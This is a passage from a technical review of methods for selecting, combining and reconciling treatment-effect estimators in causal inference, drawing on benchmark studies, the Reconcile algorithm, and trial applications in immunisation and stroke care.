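The method assumes a single best candidate, and the paper infers this from the condition that no two candidates are identical. The inference is wrong, because estimators 1 and 2 give different estimates for everyone and still tie. In that case, the procedure would probably keep both.

An analyst could remove the candidates that the data show to be worse and check whether the remaining ones agree about a patient. The remaining set has a clearer basis than the list of 28 estimators that Künzel and colleagues ran. If the data can't separate the candidates, the set will be large, and the analyst will still have to decide what to do about disagreement.

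### Scores that favour similar estimators

Curth and van der Schaar use the term "congeniality bias" for a score's tendency to favour estimators built like it. The plug-in loss in the table has this bias, since estimator 1 scores better because it makes the same error as the reference. An analyst who uses a T-learner as the reference may find that T-learners score best on held-out data, and a colleague who uses an R-learner may find that R-learners do.

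To measure the bias, they took the characteristics of people in ACIC2016 and simulated new treatments and outcomes. The ten candidates were five metalearners (S, T, R, DR and an extended S-learner), each built with linear regression or boosted trees. By default, they used 1,000 records for training and 500 for scoring. When a score failed to choose the most accurate candidate, they recorded which kind it chose instead. Counting only mistakes matters because a T-learner score that chooses a T-learner is not biased if the T-learner is the best.

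The plug-in losses often wrongly favoured estimators of the same kind as their reference, most clearly when the reference was an S-learner or an extended S-learner. The bias was also clear for an R-learner reference but weaker for a DR-learner. Losses that compare candidates with noisy scores such as Γ, rather than with a fitted estimator, showed less of this bias. Most losses also favoured candidates with the same base learner. But when the nuisance models were linear regressions, the R-loss and the doubly robust loss more often chose boosted trees.

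The R-loss and the doubly robust loss performed best overall, and the R-loss often came closest to the best possible choice. No score was best in every setting. Most of the improvement over outcome error came on randomised data with complicated effects, confounded data with simple effects, and data where a linear model suited the effect but not the outcomes.

Selecting by other scores still gave more accurate estimators than selecting by outcome error when Curth and van der Schaar restricted the candidates to those that predict outcomes. Reweighting the records to correct for differences between treated and untreated people did not change this result. So outcome error's inability to assess every type of estimator can't be the only reason it did worse. The remaining explanation is that it favors estimators that predict outcomes accurately, even when their effect estimates are less accurate.

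### Equal accuracy after tuning

Alternatively, the choice among well-tuned estimators may hardly matter. *Hyperparameter Tuning and Model Evaluation in Causal Effect Estimation* (Machlanski, Samothrakis and Clarke, 2023) concludes that most estimators are roughly equivalent if tuned thoroughly enough. The study, which is the source of the earlier example of three candidate models, covers seven estimators and nine base learners on four benchmarks (IHDP, Jobs, Twins and News).

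The conclusion depends on tuning that is impossible in practice. For each estimator, Machlanski and colleagues used the true effects to find the settings with the lowest effect error on the test data. They also recorded the effect error after tuning with scores that an analyst could compute. The table gives effect errors for both kinds of tuning, with the R-loss as the computable score.

| Estimator | Twins, true effects | Twins, R-loss | News, true effects | News, R-loss |
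|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-learner | 0.317 | 0.319 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| T-learner | 0.318 | 0.326 | 1.55 | 1.62 |
| X-learner | 0.318 | 0.323 | 1.70 | 1.78 |
| DR-learner | 0.318 | 0.323 | 1.62 | 1.73 |
| Double machine learning | 0.317 | 0.318 | 2.06 | 2.40 |
| Causal forest | 0.323 | 0.323 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| T-learner, neural networks | 0.328 | 0.332 | 2.31 | 3.76 |

Double machine learning, like the related R-learner, first removes the predictable parts of the outcome and the treatment. On Twins, every method is about equally accurate under either kind of tuning, but we may learn little about the methods from this because the benchmark takes the difference between two twins' recorded outcomes as the true effect. That difference is an individual effect, so most of the 0.317 error is probably variation that no estimator could predict. On News, the errors still range widely after ideal tuning,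 from 1.55 to 2.32. The claim of rough equivalence holds for the four metalearners in the table, but less well for the other methods.

Usable scores also gave inconsistent results. On IHDP, the best candidate in the pool had an effect error of 0.59. Selecting candidates with a score that matched each person to the most similar person in the other arm gave an average error of 0.72. Outcome error, which could assess only some of the candidates, gave 0.79. The R-loss gave 1.39 to 2.15, depending on the learner used for the nuisance models, and the plug-in loss gave 1.34 to 7.00. On News, the R-loss with decision trees did better than outcome error (1.62 against 1.71), where the best possible was 1.54. The IHDP averages come from ten versions of the data and have large standard errors, so the smaller differences may be noise.

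These results conflict with the simulations that favoured the R-loss and with Doutreligne and Varoquaux's finding that outcome error was among the worst scores. Machlanski and colleagues consider outcome error the more stable choice because it needs no further models, whereas the R-loss and plug-in loss need their own learners and settings. Choosing those requires another score, which raises the same problem.

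Good tuning also wouldn't remove the disagreement, because any two of the four metalearners with errors of about 0.318 can still differ by up to 0.636. The study reports how accurate the estimators are but not how much their predictions differ.

### A benchmark made from trials

Selection can only find the best of the available candidates, and Yu and Sun's benchmark suggests that the best is often poor. They started with 12 large randomised trials. From each, they drew training samples in which the chance of treatment depended on people's characteristics, as it would in ordinary records. They kept other trial records untouched for scoring, so they knew the treatment probabilities and could estimate Q without bias. They varied the size of the training sample, the share treated and the way treatment depended on characteristics, which gave 36 settings. Drawing 100 samples for each setting and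 trial produced the 43,200 data sets mentioned earlier.

62% of the 16 models' estimates did worse than predicting no effect, and the difference from zero was statistically significant in 94% of those cases. In 96% of the data sets, at least one model did better than predicting no effect. The table shows eight of the models on these data sets.

| Model | Most accurate | Worse than predicting no effect |
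|---|---|---|
| S-learner, boosted trees | 25.5% | 6.3% |
| S-learner, ridge regression | 12.9% | 31.2% |
| DragonNet (neural network) | 12.1% | 43.8% |
| R-learner, ridge regression | 6.2% | 61.2% |
| DR-learner, ridge regression | 6.1% | 59.2% |
| T-learner, ridge regression | 4.3% | 64.1% |
| Causal forest | 0.5% | 76.0% |
| T-learner, boosted trees | 0.5% | 76.7% |

Two of the 16 models, both forms of double machine learning, failed more than 94% of the time, which raised the average failure rate. Without them, the rate on these data sets would still be about 55%. Yu and Sun also compared the models with a constant effect for everyone. In the 25,440 data sets where that constant beat predicting no effect, only 20% of the estimates were more accurate than the constant.

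The S-learner may have done well because it tends to shrink effects toward zero, which helps when true effects are small compared with the noise, but the benchmark doesn't show that this was the cause. The R-learner, DR-learner, causal forest and double machine learning have the strongest theoretical guarantees, but models of these types were the most accurate only 30% of the time. Yu and Sun suspect that the assumptions behind the guarantees often fail in practice.

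They call an estimator with a positive Q useless, which is too strong. Suppose the true effect is 0 for half of a population and 1 for the other half, and an estimator predicts 0 and 3. Its mean squared error is 2, compared with 0.5 for predicting no effect for anyone, but it correctly identifies who benefits. Q measures the accuracy of the predicted effects, and an estimator can exaggerate effects and still rank people correctly.

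The benchmark supports the selection view in one respect. In a separate check with simulated outcomes, the ranking by Q agreed better with the ranking by true effect error as the evaluation set grew from 1,000 to 64,000 records, and Q did better than the other scores. An analyst with a large trial can therefore use Q to reject estimators that are worse than a constant effect, even if it can't tell which of the best two is better. Including the constant and the zero prediction among the candidates takes almost no extra work.

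### Simulated benchmarks and real data

Analysts without a large trial might instead choose an estimator that did well on published benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks are semi-simulated, and researchers disagree about how much the benchmark results show.

Panagopoulos compared 19 estimators on 112 semi-simulated data sets and five real ones. The real-data comparison used outcome error, the error in the average effect, and three measures of how well an estimator ranks people for treatment. On the semi-simulated data, the estimator with the lowest effect error averaged between 10th and 13th place on the three ranking measures. The estimators' order also differed between the semi-simulated and real data on the same measures. The X-learner and DragonNet had the best average ranks on the semi-simulated data, and the DR- and R-learners had the best on the real data.

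The closest comparison used two versions of a data set from the advertising company Criteo, with nearly 14 million records. Both versions have the same characteristics and treatment assignments, but one has real outcomes and the other simulated ones. Among six estimators, a T-learner with boosted trees did best on the simulated version, where the measures used the true effects, and an X-learner with boosted trees did best on the real version, where the measures could not. Several methods did well on both, so the benchmark gave some guidance. Because Panagopoulos changed the outcomes and the measures together, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the difference.

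Adding 1 to every prediction changes the effect error but not the ranking of people, so effect error and the ranking measures can reasonably favour different estimators. The gap between them doesn't show that effect error is misleading. The ranking measures are also noisy and agreed only modestly with one another, with an average rank correlation of 0.36, compared with 0.26 between ranking measures and measures that use the true effects.

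Machlanski and colleagues also point out that researchers who check effect error on a simulated benchmark during development can end up with a method that fits little beyond that benchmark. In their illustration, such an estimator has the lowest effect error of three candidates but misses the main pattern in the outcomes. Yu and Sun object that simulated outcomes may not reproduce the real variation between people that an effect estimator has to capture.

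Poinsot and colleagues argue in a 2025 paper, cited by Panagopoulos, that only a simulation provides the true effect for every person and lets researchers change one condition at a time. They also ask researchers to state and stress-test their design choices. Curth and van der Schaar similarly think researchers can learn little from the standard benchmarks about why a method performs best, and prefer simulations with adjustable features such as the complexity of the effect or the amount of confounding.

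Both sides can be right, because simulations can show when a method fails but not how often those conditions occur in hospitals or shops. The two large studies on real outcomes agree on one point, the strong performance of an S-learner with boosted trees, which won most often in Yu and Sun's trials and had the best average rank on the real data in Panagopoulos's comparison. The evidence from the second study is indirect, since none of its five real-data measures estimates effect error. Q would estimate it wherever treatment was random, and could show whether the methods with the lowest effect error in simulations also have the lowest on real outcomes.

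## The view that disagreeing estimators should be combined or corrected

Some researchers prefer to keep all the estimators rather than only the one with the best held-out score, because discarding the others also discards whatever they got right. These researchers either average the estimators' predictions or use further data to correct the estimators where they conflict.

### What averaging removes

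Let r₁ and r₂ again be the effect errors of two estimators and D their disagreement. For each person, the average of the two predictions misses the true effect by half the sum of the two estimators' errors. Squaring this, averaging over people and substituting the formula for D² gives

squared effect error of the average = (r₁² + r₂²)/2 − D²/4

The squared error of the average is therefore always D²/4 below the mean of the two squared errors. Estimators 1 and 2, which predict opposite patterns for groups A and B, each have an error of 2 and disagree by 4. The formula gives 4 − 4 = 0, and their average predicts the true effect of 2 in both groups. An analyst can calculate this reduction without knowing the true effects. For P and Q in the table of ten patients, D² is 13.6, so the squared error of their average is 3.4 below the mean of their squared errors, which remains unknown.

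Averaging two estimators that agree doesn't reduce their error. If both have a root-mean-square error of r and the average product of their errors is ρr², their average has an error of r√((1 + ρ)/2), which is 0.71r when ρ = 0 and 0.97r when ρ = 0.9. If ρ is 0.5 for every pair, averaging ten estimators reduces the error to 0.74r, and averaging more can't reduce it below 0.71r, because the average keeps the part of the error that they share.

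An average of estimators can also be less accurate than the best one. If one estimator has an effect error of 1 and another has an unrelated error of 4, their average has an error of about 2.1. When errors are unrelated, the average of two estimators is more accurate than the better one only if the worse one's error is less than about 1.7 times the better one's.

*GeoACE*, a recent test of averaging, combines five neural network estimators, each built on different assumptions about overlap and outcomes, and gives more weight to those with a lower doubly robust loss on validation data. The combination had a lower average effect error than every member on six of seven benchmarks, and on the seventh, Twins, it was almost level with the best (0.3186 against 0.3183). Adding the least accurate of the five on ACIC2017 to the other four still cut the combination's error there by 2.5%, as the formula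 predicts for an estimator whose errors differ from the rest. But averaging couldn't make up for a weak set of members on ACIC2016, where the combination had an error of 1.75 and BART alone had 1.14.

Equal weights did as well as weights based on the doubly robust loss. Picking the single member with the lowest loss was 7% worse, and fitting the weights to minimise the R-loss was 3% worse, probably because these losses are noisy and a method that follows them closely also fits the noise. However, the records of how the alternatives were tuned are incomplete, and better-tuned versions might do better.

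*Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) used a more elaborate scheme, Q-aggregation, which chooses weights by solving a penalised optimisation problem (it is unrelated to Yu and Sun's Q statistic). The data came from the release of a software feature, with an experiment as the benchmark. The models outperformed a constant effect only for the outcome that the feature targeted, and then only modestly. For the other outcomes, estimating varying effects seemed to add noise. An average of models that all find variation where there is none would still contain some of that false variation, so the candidates should include a constant effect.

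### Stacking and consensus

Stacking learns the weights from data. The analyst fits several models, predicts each person's outcome from models fitted without that person, and regresses the recorded outcomes on the predictions. The regression coefficients become the weights. The same procedure is hard to apply to treatment effects, because the data record each person's outcome but not the treatment's effect on that person.

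In *Robust CATE Estimation Using Novel Ensemble Methods*, Machluf, Frostig and colleagues (2024) avoid part of the difficulty by stacking inside an X-learner. They stack four kinds of model to predict outcomes with and without treatment, then stack the same four to predict the imputed effects. The accuracy of the imputed effects depends on the outcome models, but the analyst can compute them for everyone.

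Their other method, consensus-based averaging, keeps only the estimators that agree most. It measures agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of patients that two estimators put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The method scores each estimator by its average tau with the others, sorts the estimators by score, and averages the predictions of those above the steepest drop. If the scores were 0.80, 0.78, 0.75 and 0.40, it would keep the first three.

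Machluf and colleagues, who work for a company that analyses clinical trials, tested both methods on simulated trials of 100 to 750 patients. One scenario imitated the biology of a cancer drug, and the others used formulas of varying complexity. The table gives the typical error in the estimated effects with 500 patients, divided by the standard deviation of the true effects. Predicting the true average effect for everyone would score 1.

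| Scenario | Best single method | Worst single method | Stacked X-learner | Consensus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer drug model | 0.45 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Highly nonlinear | 0.77 | 1.08 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Slightly nonlinear, 10 characteristics | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Slightly nonlinear, 20 characteristics | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Linear | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Both combined methods were usually near the best and never near the worst, which is useful to an analyst who doesn't know which scenario they are in. By contrast, a T-learner with linear models was the best single method in the linear scenario and the worst in the highly nonlinear one. Still, each combined method had the lowest error in only two of the 16 combinations of scenario and sample size. An X-learner built on BART came within 0.05 of the consensus average everywhere except in the cancer model,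 where the consensus average was clearly better. With 100 patients and highly nonlinear effects, every method did worse than predicting the average effect for everyone.

Choosing estimators because they agree goes against the formula above, in which the gain from averaging comes from disagreement. Suppose a third estimator joins estimators 1 and 2 and predicts 3 in group A and 1 in group B. It ranks the groups as estimator 1 does, so consensus-based averaging would drop estimator 2 and predict 3.5 and 0.5, an error of 1.5. A plain average of all three predicts 2.33 and 1.67, an error of 0.33. Consensus helps when the excluded estimator is inaccurate, as the S-learner with BART was in most of these simulations, but hurts when the majority are variants of one method. Machluf and colleagues didn't include a plain average of all the candidates, so their results don't show how often each of these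 happens.

Guo and colleagues do something similar by reusing their test of which estimator is more accurate. For every pair of candidates, the test fits new outcome models, and the difference between the treated and untreated models is a new effect estimate. They average these estimates over all pairs because they cannot directly tell which pair gives the best one.

### The reference class problem

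Averaging conflicting estimates gives one number, but it doesn't show which of them was wrong. That question stems from an older one in the philosophy of statistics, the reference class problem. A prediction about one person from group data depends on which group the analyst puts the person in, and every person belongs to many groups.

Chang, Diana and Tolbert (2024), in *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference*, illustrate the reference class problem with the case of Charles Shonubi, whom officers caught at John F. Kennedy Airport with 103 heroin-filled balloons in his digestive tract. The court had to estimate how much he had smuggled over what may have been eight trips. A government statistician based the estimate on other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport. He could have used smugglers caught anywhere, or toll booth operators, since Shonubi was one, and each group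 would have given a different estimate. Vegetabile's example of a person with two correct but opposite CATEs shows the same problem for treatment effects.

Chang and colleagues also cite the use of aspirin, which doctors recommend to people at high risk of heart disease. Three accepted scores measure that risk, and for at least 60% of the patients who might receive aspirin, the recommendation depended on which score the doctor used. Chang and colleagues count this as disagreement between CATE estimators, but the scores predict heart disease, not the effect of aspirin.

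*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) starts with a forecast for each individual and tests the forecasts against groups, rather than choosing a group and deriving a person's risk from it. If it rains on every odd day and no even day, a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is right on average overall but wrong on odd days, when it always rains. A good forecaster should be right on average in every group of days that can be identified from information available beforehand, such as Tuesdays that follow two days of rain. Forecasts that meet this standard are called calibrated on those groups.

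Two forecasters who use the same information and pass all such tests must end up agreeing. Suppose the first forecaster's probability of rain kept exceeding the second's by 10 percentage points or more. Anyone could identify the days on which this happens beforehand by comparing the two forecasts, so those days are themselves a group on which the forecasters can be tested. The average forecasts in that group differ by at least 10 points, so the frequency of rain can match at most one of them, and at least one forecaster fails the test. Large disagreements must therefore eventually stop, and this argument doesn't require anyone to choose a reference class.

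Dawid acknowledges that this result is of little help for one person. The forecasts agree only in the limit, and changing finitely many of them would not affect whether a forecaster passes the calibration test. No method can guarantee calibrated forecasts whatever the weather does. The forecasts also depend on the information used. If one forecaster sees wind speeds and the other doesn't, they can both be calibrated on their own information and still differ forever.

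### The Reconcile algorithm

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, turn Dawid's argument into an algorithm for finite data, called Reconcile. It starts with two models that predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and with records that neither model has seen. The analyst chooses ε, the smallest difference between the two predictions that matters, and α, the largest share of people for whom a difference that large is tolerable.

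1. Find everyone for whom the two predictions differ by more than ε. If they make up less than a share α of the population, stop.
2. Split them into those for whom model 1 predicts more and those for whom model 2 does.
3. In each of the two groups, compare each model's average prediction with the average recorded outcome. This gives four gaps.
4. Multiply the square of each gap by the group's share of the population, and pick the largest result.
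5. Shift that model's predictions for that group by the gap, so that its average there matches the data, and go back to step 1.

Some gap is always large enough to be worth correcting. At least one of the two groups contains at least half of the people in conflict, and so at least α/2 of the population. The models' average predictions in that group differ by more than ε, so at least one model's average is off from the recorded average by at least ε/2. Correcting a gap lowers the model's mean squared error by exactly the group's share of the population times the gap squared. For example, if a model predicts 0.40 on average for a tenth of the population and the recorded average is 0.30, lowering its predictions for that group by 0.10 reduces its error by 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001.

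Each round therefore lowers one model's squared error by at least αε²/8, or αε²/16 after allowing for rounding. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the algorithm must stop after at most 16(B₁ + B₂)/(αε²) rounds, where B₁ and B₂ are the models' starting errors. Behzad and colleagues ran the algorithm 4,517 times on pairs of ordinary prediction models. It always finished within seven rounds, while the bound ranged from 344 to 5,256.

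Roth and colleagues conclude that if two equally accurate models disagree substantially, at least one can be improved, because the disagreement shows where to improve them. But the corrected models may be of a different type. Marx and colleagues' four straight-line classifiers tie because no straight line does better, and patching one would mean it was no longer a straight line. An analyst who needs a simple model for legal or practical reasons still faces the original conflict.

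The guarantee also needs a lot of data. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, about 1/(α³ε²) records are enough, however complicated the models are. That is 200,000 records for α = 0.05 and ε = 0.2, the values Behzad and colleagues used. One of their data sets has 1,000 records, of which Reconcile used 200. Reconcile still worked well there, but experience rather than the theorem supports using it on data sets of that size.

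The models will still disagree about some people. Roth and colleagues discuss one of them, Kasey, who is in the last 1% on whom the models differ and takes no comfort from their agreement about everyone else. They answer that there are few people like Kasey, so an institution can send such cases to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction favours the person. This repeats the advice to withhold judgement, but for a group whose size the analyst has chosen in advance.

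With more than two models, the analyst can reconcile two, then reconcile one of the results with a third, and so on. Behzad and colleagues found this more accurate than a majority vote on yes-or-no outcomes, and much less sensitive to bad models. Two or three random predictors were enough to make the vote inaccurate, while the reconciled model stayed accurate until every model was random. But when the outcome was a number, a community's crime rate, a plain average of the models was clearly more accurate than reconciliation. This result is more relevant to treatment effects, which are also numbers. The order in which the models are reconciled also matters, and on one data set different orders gave mean squared errors of 0.146 and 0.155.

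They also prove that reconciling a bad model with a good one leaves the bad model's error within 4ε + 3α of the good one's. At their own settings that margin is 0.95, which is too large to be useful, since a model that gives everyone a probability of 0.5 has an error of only 0.25. The evidence for robustness therefore comes from the experiments.

### Reconciling treatment effects

Chang and colleagues proposed using Reconcile on CATE estimators, and Behzad and colleagues built and tested a version. Steps 3 to 5 use the mean outcome of the group's treated members minus that of its untreated members, instead of the average outcome.

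No score gives a reason to choose between estimators 1 and 2, but a held-out trial can refute both. In group A, where the true effect is 2, they predict 4 and 0. Suppose the trial has 1,000 people in each group, half of them treated, and outcomes have a standard deviation of 10 as before. The difference in mean outcomes between treated and untreated people in group A then has a standard error of about 0.63. If that difference is 2, estimator 1's prediction is more than three standard errors too high and estimator 2's is more than three too low.

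With ε = 1, Reconcile would shift estimator 1 from 4 to 2 in group A. The estimators would still differ by 2 there, so it would then shift estimator 2 from 0 to 2. Two more rounds would bring them into agreement in group B. Each round would lower one estimator's squared error by 0.5 × 2² = 2, so each estimator's error would fall from 4 to 2 and then to 0.

A real trial's contrasts wouldn't be exactly 2. If they were 2.5 in A and 1.6 in B, both estimators would end with those numbers, so they would agree but share an error of about 0.45. With 100 people in each group, the standard error would be 2, as large as the errors that need correcting. Reconcile doesn't test whether a gap could be due to chance, so it would shift the estimates anyway, and the estimators would agree on a noisy number.

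Averaging gets this example exactly right with no further data, but only because the two errors cancel. If the two estimators predicted 4 and 3 in group A, their average would be 3.5, while Reconcile with ε = 0.5 and the same trial would lower both to 2. If both predicted 4, Reconcile would have no disagreement to act on and would leave the error in place. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that their method guarantees agreement but can stop well short of the truth.

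Behzad and colleagues tested the causal version on the conflicting pairs of estimators they had found in the Twins and National Study data. They set ε at 0.04 and repeated each experiment 20 times. Reconcile finished in 1 to 18 rounds and reduced the disagreement to zero in nearly all cases. The estimators' errors also fell, though sometimes only slightly.

The drop in disagreement is not very informative, because the algorithm runs until disagreement is low. The fall in error matters more, and it depends on how accurate the contrasts are. The National Study data have 10,391 students in 173 subgroups, so an average subgroup has about 60 students, of whom about 20 did the exercises. With an outcome standard deviation of 0.5, the contrast in one subgroup has a standard error of about 0.14, more than three times ε. If the estimators conflict in 30 subgroups, pooling those subgroups reduces the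 standard error to about 0.025. Reconcile is therefore less reliable for the last few disagreements than for widespread ones.

### When the contrasts are wrong

A CATE estimator is checked against an estimated difference between treated and untreated outcomes, whereas an ordinary prediction model is checked against recorded outcomes, such as whether it rained. The estimated difference is sound in a randomised trial, but confounding can distort it in observational data.

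Suppose the data for groups A and B come from hospital records, and doctors give the drug less often to frail patients. Frailty lowers recovery by 10 points but isn't recorded. If 30% of treated patients and 60% of untreated ones are frail, frailty lowers average recovery by 3 points more among the untreated, so the contrast is 5 in both groups when the true effect is 2. Reconcile would shift estimators 1 and 2 until both predicted 5 for everyone. They would then agree completely, but their errors in estimating the effect would have grown from 2 to 3. They would still have improved by the algorithm's measure, because error in the proof is distance from the contrasts.

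Behzad and colleagues assume that there is no unmeasured confounding, which rules this case out. Recorded differences between treated and untreated people can also bias the estimates, because the full version of their algorithm compares all the treated people in a group with all the untreated, without adjusting for who was likely to get treated. A comparison like this exaggerated the effect of the get-out-the-vote calls. An analyst could avoid this bias by averaging the DR-learner's scores over the group, which corrects for treatment probabilities. Behzad and colleagues hoped that Reconcile might provide some of this protection, but they note that it checks too few groups to do so.

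*Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) raises a more general objection to combining models. When the data don't identify an effect, several causal models can fit equally well and contradict one another, and averaging them rarely gives the right answer. In the hospital example, one estimator might assume that no unrecorded difference matters and estimate the effect as 5. Another might assume that frailty explains the whole contrast and estimate it as 0. Their average, 2.5, happens to be close to the truth. Adding three more estimators that ignore frailty would move the average to 4 without adding any information about frailty. Reconcile would do worse than the average, because it would shift the second estimator to 5 and leave the first unchanged.

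D'Amour's own evidence comes from ordinary prediction. With 39 colleagues, D'Amour trained sets of neural networks that mostly differed only in their random starting weights and were about equally accurate on test data. On stress tests, such as pixelated images or scans from a different type of camera, their performance varied much more, sometimes ten times as much. Averaging the networks often helped, but where they varied most, the average could do worse than the best single network. D'Amour thinks the remedy lies outside the models, in defining more clearly what they should estimate, adding constraints from subject knowledge and collecting better data.

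The objection is much weaker in a randomised trial. The trial identifies the CATE, so estimators conflict because of limited data and their different defaults, and averaging and Reconcile can reduce the resulting errors. Outside trials, the objection also applies to groups that never get the treatment. If no patient over 80 received the drug, every estimator's prediction for an 85-year-old is an extrapolation, and so is their average. Reconcile has no treated patients of that age to compare with untreated ones. If it pools the older patients with younger ones on whom the estimators also conflict, it will shift the older patients' predictions by a gap it measured on the younger ones.

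## The view that individual predictions should give way to group averages

The Reconcile algorithm shifts individual predictions until they match the average effects in groups where two estimators conflict. Some statisticians and economists would instead report the group averages and claim little about individuals, because a trial can refute a group average but not a prediction for one person.

Suppose a model predicts that aspirin will lower the risk of death or dependency by 3 percentage points for each of 10,000 stroke patients in a randomised trial. If the model is right, the rates of death or dependency in the treated and untreated halves should differ by about 3 points, with a standard error of about 1, so a difference of zero would be strong evidence against it.

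Group averages also become precise much faster than individual predictions as the sample grows. *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) relies on a bound that Charles Stone proved in 1982. If the CATE is known only to be smooth, with p bounded derivatives in d characteristics, the worst-case error of any estimator shrinks no faster than N^(−p/(2p+d)), where N is the number of people. With one derivative and 20 characteristics, the exponent is −1/22, so halving the error can take about four million (2²²) times as many people. Halving the standard error of a group average takes four times as many people, regardless of the number of characteristics. An estimator can do far better if the effect depends on only a few characteristics, but analysts can't test that assumption.

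Chernozhukov and colleagues treat an estimator's predictions as a possibly biased and noisy "proxy" for the CATE and use trial data to measure how well the proxy tracks the CATE.

### Splitting, sorting and comparing

Their method works with any estimator:

1. Divide the people in a randomised trial at random into two parts.
2. Train the estimator on the first part and predict the effect for everyone in the second.
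3. Sort the second part by predicted effect and cut the list into fifths.
4. In each fifth, compare the average outcomes of treated and untreated people.
5. Regress the observed effects on the predicted ones.
6. Compare the characteristics of people in the top and bottom fifths.

The second part serves the same purpose as the validation half in Künzel and colleagues' analysis.

The regression in Step 5 needs a stand-in for each person's effect. In a trial with an even chance of treatment, this can be the one used in Yu and Sun's Q statistic, which is twice the outcome for treated people and minus twice the outcome for untreated people. Including predicted outcomes as a control makes the regression less noisy. Its slope estimates the covariance between the true CATE and the prediction, divided by the variance of the prediction. A slope of 1 means the predicted differences between people are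 right on average, and a slope of 0.5 means they are twice as large as they should be. A slope of 0 means either that the effect doesn't vary with the recorded characteristics or that the estimator didn't detect how it varies.

The analyst can correct each prediction by replacing it with the average effect plus the slope times (prediction − average prediction). Estimator 1 predicts 4 for group A and 0 for group B, and estimator 2 predicts the reverse. The true effect is 2 in both groups, so the slope is 0 for both estimators. After correction, both predict 2 for everyone and no longer disagree. The correction doesn't remove disagreement in general, because it only rescales each estimator's predictions. Two estimators that rank many types of people differently will usually still do so after the correction.

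To illustrate the correction, Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated giving 1,000 people a treatment with no effect and trained a random forest on half of them. The forest predicted effects that varied with the one recorded characteristic, and the correction removed 68% of the error. Over 1,000 repetitions, it removed 65% on average, compared with 18% when the true effect varied strongly.

The results depend on how people are divided between the parts, so two researchers with the same data could reach different conclusions. Chernozhukov and colleagues repeat the whole procedure, 250 times in their application, and report the median estimate, the median of each end of the confidence interval, and the median p-value. Their most general proof requires doubling the median p-value, but they advise against it because the undoubled value was already conservative in their computational experiments.

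Repeated splitting requires a lot of computation when a model takes long to train. Imai and Li (2025), in a comment published with the paper, call this computation prohibitive for complex models and propose basing the uncertainty on the random assignment of treatment instead. Wager (2024), in *Sequential Validation of Treatment Heterogeneity*, proposes training on the earlier batches of data and testing on the next one.

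### An immunisation programme in India

The application is an experiment in the Indian state of Haryana, whose government wanted to know where to run an expensive immunisation programme of small incentives, text-message reminders and local "ambassadors". Twenty-five villages got the full package and 78 got none. Over 12 months, treated villages averaged 10.1 measles shots a month for young children, compared with 7.3 in the others. The team trained four kinds of model on 36 village characteristics and kept the two that fitted the effects best, an elastic net (a penalised linear regression) and a neural network.

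| | Elastic net | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect, shots per village per month | +2.8 | +2.4 |
| Slope (95% interval) | 1.05 (0.83 to 1.26) | 0.90 (0.69 to 1.11) |
| Effect in the most affected fifth | +13.2 (8.2 to 18.7) | +11.2 (7.7 to 14.5) |
| Effect in the least affected fifth | −8.0 (−13.4 to −2.6) | −6.6 (−10.4 to −2.8) |
| Earlier measles vaccination by 15 months, most affected fifth | 13% | 13% |
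| Earlier measles vaccination by 15 months, least affected fifth | 24% | 26% |

With either model, the programme raised immunisation most where it had been lowest and apparently reduced it in some other villages. Chernozhukov and colleagues hadn't predicted this pattern, but they suggest that small incentives may have put off parents who were already motivated. A government could use the finding without trusting the prediction for any particular village.

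The estimates rest on few villages. If the second part contains half of the 103 villages, a fifth of it is about ten villages, and only two or three of those had the programme. Taking medians over 250 splits makes the result less dependent on one division of the data, but it doesn't add villages.

### Seventeen methods on two stroke trials

The aspirin study discussed in earlier sections applies the same principle to individual predictions. In the journal version, *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects*, Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2026) trained 17 methods on two-thirds of the International Stroke Trial and tested them on the remaining third. They did the same with the Chinese Acute Stroke Trial and with the two trials merged. They also trained on European patients and tested on the rest, and trained on one trial and tested on the other. Besides plots,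 they used three numerical measures, treating values closer to 1 as better.

The c-for-benefit measures how well a model ranks patients by benefit. The analyst pairs each treated patient with an untreated one who has the same predicted effect. A pair counts as a benefit if only the untreated patient died or became dependent, as a harm if only the treated one did, and as no effect otherwise. The analyst then compares every pair with every other pair. *Performance metrics for models designed to predict treatment effect* defines the score as the share of these comparisons in which the pair with the larger observed benefit also had the larger predicted benefit, leaving out comparisons where the observed benefits are equal. A score of 0.5 is usually taken to mean an uninformative model and 1 a perfect one, as in *Measuring the Performance of Survival Models to Personalize Treatment Choices*.

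The model-based version of this score, mbcb, uses the model's predicted outcomes with and without treatment instead of the observed outcomes. It therefore measures how well the model would rank patients if its predictions were right, and it can't be computed for methods that predict only treatment effects.

The calibration-based pseudo R-squared sorts patients into groups by predicted effect. It takes the average gap between the groups' predicted and observed effects and divides it by the average gap between the trial's overall effect and the groups' observed effects. The score is 1 minus this ratio, so a model that does only as well as assigning everyone the overall effect scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

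The table gives nine of the 17 methods, with death or dependency at six months in the International Stroke Trial as the outcome.

| Method | c-for-benefit, training | c-for-benefit, test | mbcb, test | Calibration, training | Calibration, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-learner, logistic regression | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.69 | −1.70 |
| T-learner, random forests | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.25 | −5.86 |
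| S-learner, logistic regression | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.14 | −0.64 |
| S-learner, boosted trees | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.32 | −3.07 |
| X-learner, BART | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| DR-learner, random forests | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.54 | −5.36 |
| Causal forest | 0.59 | 0.51 | – | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Bayesian causal forest | 0.52 | 0.52 | – | 0.06 | −0.01 |
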